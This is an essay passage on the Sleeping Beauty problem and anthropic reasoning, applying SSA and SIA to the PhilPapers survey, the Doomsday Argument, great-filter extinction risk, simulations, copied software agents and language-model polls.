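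Before the experiment, Beauty's credence that the two coins match is 1/2. If she wakes and sees heads, all she has learned about the world is that at least one coin landed heads. That rules out two tails and leaves three equally likely results, only one of which is a match, so under the Halfer Rule her credence in a match drops to 1/3. It also drops to 1/3 if she sees tails. She can therefore be certain on Sunday that her credence will fall. This violates the Reflection Principle, and it is worse than the violation for which halfers criticize Elga, because here Beauty wakes equally often however the coins land.

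SSA gives the right answer in Conitzer's case. If the reference class is Beauty's two wakings, the fraction of them in which she sees heads is 1 after two heads, 1/2 after either mixed result, and 0 after two tails. Her credence in a match is then 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2), or 1/2. SIA gives the same answer. Neal's rule gives very nearly the same answer, even though it leaves out "I" and "now", as the Halfer Rule does. Unlike the Halfer Rule, it includes every detail of the experience, and Beauty has two chances of an experience exactly like this one after two heads but only one after a mixed result. The case therefore counts against one way of being a halfer, but it gives a follower of SSA no reason to switch to SIA.

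### Is the count evidence of truth?

Bourget and Chalmers discuss three possible uses for their surveys. Future historians may want the results, and philosophers can use them to check claims about which views their colleagues hold. The results might also be a guide to the truth, if philosophy tends to converge on it. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy does, and they decline to claim this use.

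A simple model shows what the claim would require. Assume that either one-third or one-half is correct, that the two were equally likely before the survey, and that each of the 199 people who took a side chose correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others. Each vote in the lead then multiplies the odds on one-third by p/(1 − p). One-third led by 119 − 80 = 39 votes, so the odds become (p/(1 − p))³⁹ to 1.

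| Probability that each philosopher is right | Odds on one-third if all 199 judge independently | Odds on one-third if they judge in blocks of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1 to 5 | 1 to 1.2 |
| 51% | 5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 55% | 2,500 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 60% | 7 million to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |

The middle column shows how sensitive the answer is to p. The survey is evidence for one-half if p is 49%, modest evidence for one-third if p is 51%, and overwhelming evidence for one-third if p is 55%. No one knows which figure is right, because philosophers have no list of solved puzzles of this kind to measure their reliability against.

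Independence is an even less realistic assumption. Philosophers form their views on Sleeping Beauty by reading the same few arguments. If Elga's second step is faulty, everyone it persuaded is wrong for the same reason, and counting them separately counts one mistake many times. The last column is only a rough illustration of the effect, because the real pattern of influence is unknown. If the respondents formed blocks of ten who always agreed, the lead of 39 would be equivalent to a lead of about four independent votes. At 55% reliability, the odds would fall from 2,500 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

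The model also leaves out the roughly 170 respondents who were undecided. If they knew the arguments and found none convincing, their indecision is a reason to doubt that the arguments are as strong as either side believes.

### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

Someone might give more weight to specialists, since the few decision theorists who took a side on Sleeping Beauty favoured one-third by seven to one. The same policy has an awkward result in Newcomb's problem, where a very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. You may take both boxes or only the closed one, which holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. Among 48 decision theorists in the survey, 73% (about 35 people) would take both boxes and 21% (about 10) would take only one. If each judged independently and had a 55% chance of being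 right, the simple model would give odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of taking both.

Bensinger calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" on this question, because people who take only the closed box usually end up richer. One reader, who would take both boxes, objected in the comments that such a result should make others take the view more seriously. Bensinger appears to have replied that "argument screens off authority", meaning that once you understand the arguments that persuaded the experts, their agreement adds little, because counting both would count the same evidence twice.

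The same reasoning applies to Sleeping Beauty. The thirders' lead may be a weak reason to favour one-third for someone who has never studied the problem, and a much weaker one for someone who has worked through Elga's proof and the replies. It would be inconsistent to cite decision theorists as authorities for one-third and then dismiss them on Newcomb's problem without a separate reason to trust them more on Sleeping Beauty.

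Their answers to the two questions may not be independent. Causal decision theorists favour taking both boxes, and they also have a betting argument for being thirders, which comes from Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that loses $15 if the coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails. At each waking she may accept another that wins $10 after heads and loses $10 after tails. A halfer who follows causal decision theory regards all of these bets as fair, but if she takes them all she loses $5 however the coin lands. Rachael Briggs found a similar set of bets that guarantees a loss for thirders who follow evidential decision theory, the rival view, which favours taking one box. Beauty bets $15 on heads on Sunday, then accepts bets that lose $20 after heads and win $5 at each waking after tails, so she loses $5 either way. A decision theorist who already favours taking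 both boxes therefore has a reason to answer one-third that does not depend on SIA.

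## Use of the result in disputes about doomsday and AI

The Doomsday Argument applies SSA to the future of humanity. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised it in the 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it at length. It starts from birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Everyone alive today would be among the very first humans if humanity lasted for millions of years and spread through space, but fairly typical if it died out soon. Carter and Leslie concluded that our birth rank is evidence that humanity will die out soon.

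### The argument in numbers

Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, the two figures used in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000). Suppose also that ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and so on makes the two totals equally likely. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, you are equally likely to have any birth rank from first to last. The probability of your actual rank is therefore 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is.

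The first probability is 1,000 times the second, so by Bayes' theorem even odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total. Your credence in it rises from 50% to 99.9%. Someone who began with a credence of 1% would end up at 91%. The exact birth rank doesn't matter, as long as it is below 200 billion. Olum puts it at about 60 billion and gets the same factor.

SIA adds an earlier step. If the total is 200 trillion, there are 1,000 times as many people you might be, so your existence favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, and the odds return to even. The two factors cancel for any pair of totals, because each equals the ratio of the larger total to the smaller. Someone who accepts SIA can still fear extinction, but only for reasons other than the doomsday argument. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*,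 Bostrom and Ćirković credit Dennis Dieks with first making this reply, in 1992, and Tomáš Kopf and colleagues with first showing that the cancellation is exact.

### The parallel with Monday

If we divide the 200 trillion people into 1,000 successive blocks of 200 billion, the smaller total is one block and the larger is 1,000. This is like a version of Sleeping Beauty in which she wakes once after heads and 1,000 times after tails. If you learn that your birth rank is about 100 billion, you know that you are in the first block, just as Beauty knows that this is her first waking when she learns that it is Monday.

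| Position | Credence in the smaller total before learning one's birth rank | Credence after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's halfer (SSA) | 50% | 99.9% |
| Thirder (SIA) | 0.1% | 50% |
| Double halfer | 50% | 50% |

Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, used this parallel to argue that thirders must reject the Doomsday Argument, while halfers should accept that doom is imminent. Dieks thinks the halfers are wrong, because people who forgot the date would have to change their beliefs about the future drastically, and learning the date again would only reverse that change. Our ordinary estimates of extinction risk already account for when we live, so our place in history gives no reason to adjust them again. Dieks holds that this reasoning does not need SIA.

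The double halfer's row is an exception to Dieks's claim about halfers, but in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein objects to anyone who refuses to update on being early. Suppose you don't yet know your birth rank and give each total 50%. There is a 49.95% chance of learning that your rank is above 200 billion, which would make you certain of the larger total. Otherwise you learn that you are early and, on this view, stay at 50%. Your expected credence in the larger total after learning your rank is therefore about 75%, although it is 50% now. Adelstein compares this to a bet on the terms "heads I win, tails we're even". Double halfers can reply that they already reject ordinary conditioning on news about one's own location, but they still have to explain why this predictable rise is reasonable.

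### What the survey count can show about doomsday

Nobody appears to have cited the 2020 PhilPapers Survey for or against the Doomsday Argument. Most papers in the dispute are older than the survey, and Adelstein's newer paper does not mention it. Any link between the survey result and human extinction is therefore an inference from the lead of one-third over one-half, and it depends on SIA, which many thirders may not accept.

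The survey's 19% for one-half includes any double halfers, whose credence would stay at 50% in the table above, so it does not measure how many philosophers are committed to the Doomsday Argument. Even a halfer who agrees with Lewis about Beauty may avoid the argument's conclusion by leaving future people out of the reference class. Adelstein calls that choice "strangely parochial", but it is consistent with SSA.

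We also cannot count the 119 thirders as opponents of the Doomsday Argument. Some of them may use SSA with a broad reference class, such as all human experiences. They would still agree with other thirders about Monday, because one extra waking hardly changes the size of the class. But the two hypotheses about humanity's future differ a thousandfold in the number of people, and so in the size of the class. Thirders who use SSA this way would therefore accept the Doomsday Argument, contrary to what Dieks says about thirders.

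Including extraterrestrials in the reference class can change this result. If the class contains 200 quadrillion aliens however long humanity lasts, it is almost the same size on either hypothesis, and the factor of 1,000 in favour of a short future shrinks to about 1.001. Olum reports that Bostrom accepts a conclusion of this kind, but Olum objects that humanity's prospects should not depend on whether anyone lives in regions of the universe that can never affect us.

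### Was anyone bound to be born?

Olum's main case for SIA shows why someone could be a halfer about Beauty and still reject the Doomsday Argument. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Your credence in heads should then be 99% under SSA and 50% under SIA.

To decide between them, Olum imagines two experiments with people who already exist. In the first, the experimenter tosses the coin and then picks ten or 1,000 subjects at random from a very large pool. You are 100 times more likely to be picked after tails, so if you are picked, you should begin with a credence of 1% in heads and move to 50% on seeing a low room number. In the second, the experimenter includes you whatever the result of the toss and fills the remaining places with other people. Being picked is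 then no evidence about the toss, so you should begin at 50% and move to 99% on seeing a low room number.

Olum expects both sides to agree about these two experiments and to disagree only about which one resembles creation. The random draw treats every participant alike. In the other experiment, you have a guaranteed place, but most of the people in the rooms did not and could not reason as you do. To compare your existence to a guaranteed place, you would have to believe that God had to create you in particular.

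Lewis answered one-half because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, but no one knows in advance that they will be born. A halfer who finds Lewis's reason convincing could therefore agree with Olum about the Doomsday Argument.

Bostrom and Ćirković reply mainly with the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, in which a philosopher uses SIA to overrule physicists. Olum had accepted that the philosopher would be right if the rival theories began with equal probabilities, but suggested that theories with larger universes might deserve lower ones. Similarly, most people refuse to give a stranger a dollar today for a promise of ten tomorrow, and they still refuse if the promise is ten million, so their trust must fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

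Bostrom and Ćirković answer with two theories that agree about the size of the universe but differ a trillionfold in how densely observers populate it. Penalizing larger universes doesn't affect the choice between these theories, so the presumptuous philosopher problem remains. They also point out that cosmologists show no preference for small universes. This is a strong reply to Olum's suggestion, but it does not establish the Doomsday Argument, which Bostrom and Ćirković call inconclusive. They would let the reference class vary with an observer's situation at the time, and they hold that one may reject the assumptions the argument needs.

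### Bombs, random numbers and revised arguments

Adelstein rejects the Doomsday Argument because it leads to strange predictions. For example, a bomb might be set to destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47, at a time when humanity faces few other threats. The chance of a 47 is 2%. If the explosion would keep the human total at 200 billion, and survival would raise it to 200 trillion, SSA multiplies the odds on a 47 by 1,000, so your credence that the bomb will go off should be about 95%.

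Bostrom has defended similar results by saying that sound probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual circumstances. Adelstein answers that the problem is what SSA implies the people in the example should expect, whether or not they turn out to be wrong. The probability of a future event should not depend on how many people will live as a result. This is a serious objection to using SSA with all humans as the reference class, and its strength does not depend on how many philosophers are thirders.

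Some authors have tried to rebuild the Doomsday Argument so that SIA cannot cancel it. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) averages over the ways observers might be distributed in space and finds that a preference for a larger total number of observers has no effect on the number expected locally. Simpson estimates the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century, under both SSA and SIA. If Simpson is right, this estimate does not depend on whether one sides with the thirders or the halfers.

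In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen starts from importance instead of birth rank. If we can shape the whole future of humanity, we are among the most important people who will ever live, which is surprising. Mogensen argues that we should therefore become more confident that humanity will not outlast the present era, or much less confident that we can affect the long-run future.

### Extinction risk from AI

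SIA cancels the Doomsday Argument, but another argument from SIA can raise the probability we assign to extinction. Katja Grace presented it in 2010 as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. Something must stop most planets from producing civilisations that spread across space. This "filter" may come early, for example if life rarely begins, or late, if civilisations like ours usually perish before they spread. Adelstein's example of a late filter is AI that wipes out the civilisation that builds it.

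Suppose that exactly one civilisation in our region of the universe will spread, whether the filter is early or late. If the filter is early, only that civilisation reaches our stage. If it is late, 1,000 civilisations reach our stage and 999 of them perish. A late filter means 1,000 times as many people in our position, so SIA favours it by 1,000 to 1. Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people at our stage, the odds don't change. If it also contains the descendants of the civilisation that spreads, and they vastly outnumber everyone else, people at our stage make up about 1,000 times as large a share of the class when the filter is late, so SSA favours a late filter almost as strongly as SIA does.

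A thirder who accepts SIA therefore has less reason to worry about the birth-rank argument for doom and more reason to worry about Grace's. Adelstein accepts that SIA favours late filters but doubts that we are probably doomed. If the universe is infinite, it contains infinitely many people like us wherever the filter lies. Surviving civilisations might also simulate huge numbers of people living at an early stage of history, so a world where many civilisations survive could contain more people in our position. Adelstein acknowledges that these replies are speculative. Any precise estimate based on the filter is speculative too.

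Grace's argument would raise the probability of late dangers in general, rather than AI specifically. An AI that destroyed its makers might itself spread through space, and then it would not explain why we see no signs of other civilizations. Nobody seems to have used the survey to adjust an estimate of extinction risk from AI.

### Simulations and digital minds

According to Bostrom's simulation argument, if advanced civilisations run enough simulations of people like us, we are probably in one. Thirders and halfers can agree on that conditional. If there are 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and nobody can tell which they are, your credence that you are simulated should be 1,000/1,001. The same reasoning appears in the first step of Elga's proof, where Beauty divides her credence in tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. Lewis, who was a halfer, accepted that step.

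SSA and SIA can give different probabilities that simulations of people like us exist. Suppose a world with no simulations and a world with 1,000 simulated people for each unsimulated one are initially equally likely. Under SSA, if the reference class includes only people with experiences like ours, the two worlds remain equally likely, and your credence that you are simulated is about 50%. Under SIA, the second world is 1,001 times as likely as the first, and your credence rises to 99.8%. Both figures assume that simulated people have experiences. If they can't, anyone who has experiences is not simulated.

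Digital minds also affect what the Doomsday Argument predicts. Adelstein notes that if future people are too different from us to belong in our reference class, the argument implies only that there will be few more people like us. If digital minds fall outside the class, a future full of them would fit that conclusion without extinction, but if they fall inside it, their enormous numbers make such a future less likely under SSA. SIA cancels this effect, as it does for human descendants. None of this depends on how many philosophers answered one-third, and nobody appears to have cited the survey in connection with simulations or digital minds either.

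### Copied agents and Armstrong's decision theory

An operator can run several copies of a software agent, or erase its memory between runs. If a coin toss decides whether the agent runs once or twice, and the agent cannot tell the runs apart, it is in Beauty's position. Its designer would have to decide what it should do, and Armstrong argues that the designer can do so without first choosing between one-third and one-half.

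In Armstrong's example, somebody offers Beauty a coupon at every waking. It costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since she cannot tell her wakings apart, she will make the same choice each time. Suppose that on Sunday she wants to maximise the total gain across all her wakings. Buying the coupon loses her x after heads and gains her 2(1 − x) after tails, so the expected gain is

½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2.

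This is positive whenever the price is below £2/3, so she should buy as if her credence in tails were 2/3. Now suppose she treats her wakings as separate people and wants to maximise their average gain. After tails the average is 1 − x, so the expected gain is ½ − x, and she should buy at any price below £1/2, as a halfer would.

She uses a probability of 1/2 for the toss in both calculations, and only her goals differ. If she also cares about the average welfare of M people outside the experiment, the highest price she should pay is (2M + 2)/(3M + 4). This equals the credence in tails that SSA gives when the reference class contains M outside observers. Armstrong's Beauty therefore has to know whom she cares about, just as a follower of SSA has to choose a reference class.

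Selfish agents are harder to deal with. When Beauty cares only about her present self, her price is the thirder's if she identifies that self by its body and the halfer's if she identifies it by its psychology. Armstrong's treatment of these cases also requires agents to treat their choices as linked, and a causal decision theorist may object because neither choice causes the other.

Armstrong treats the Doomsday Argument in the same way. One coupon pays £1 if humanity survives to reach the larger total, and another pays £1 if an unrelated event of equal probability occurs. Someone who cares about average welfare will prefer the second coupon, because a pound raises the average more when fewer people exist. With totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people and a probability of 1/2 for each event, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much. The buyer looks afraid of doom but has not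 raised their estimate of the probability of extinction. Someone who cares about total welfare values the coupons equally.

With Armstrong's method, the designer of a copied agent decides what to reward rather than what credence the agent should have. An agent scored on every run does best by betting as a thirder, and one scored on the average over each experiment does best by betting as a halfer. Philosophers' votes for one-third don't help the designer choose between these scoring rules. The method leaves open what the agent should believe, so a thirder or halfer can still maintain that the original question has a right answer.

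### What language models answer

The website Qualia Garden put the survey's question to 39 language models, and 87% of them chose one-third, compared with 60% of the philosophers who took a side. However, the poll wrongly gives the number of philosophers who answered as 1,779 instead of 429, and it counted a garbled output as a vote for one-third.

Researchers have made more careful comparisons on other topics. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compares language models with 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science on scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe the world as it really is. The physicists and philosophers had rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0% to 100%, which records partial agreement better than a forced choice does. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of Sleeping Beauty.

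Even an accurate poll of language models would add little to the case for one-third. Developers train these models on overlapping collections of text, which include the philosophical literature and popular explanations of the puzzle. If those texts favour one-third, many models will give that answer for the same reason, and 39 matching answers may provide little more evidence than one.
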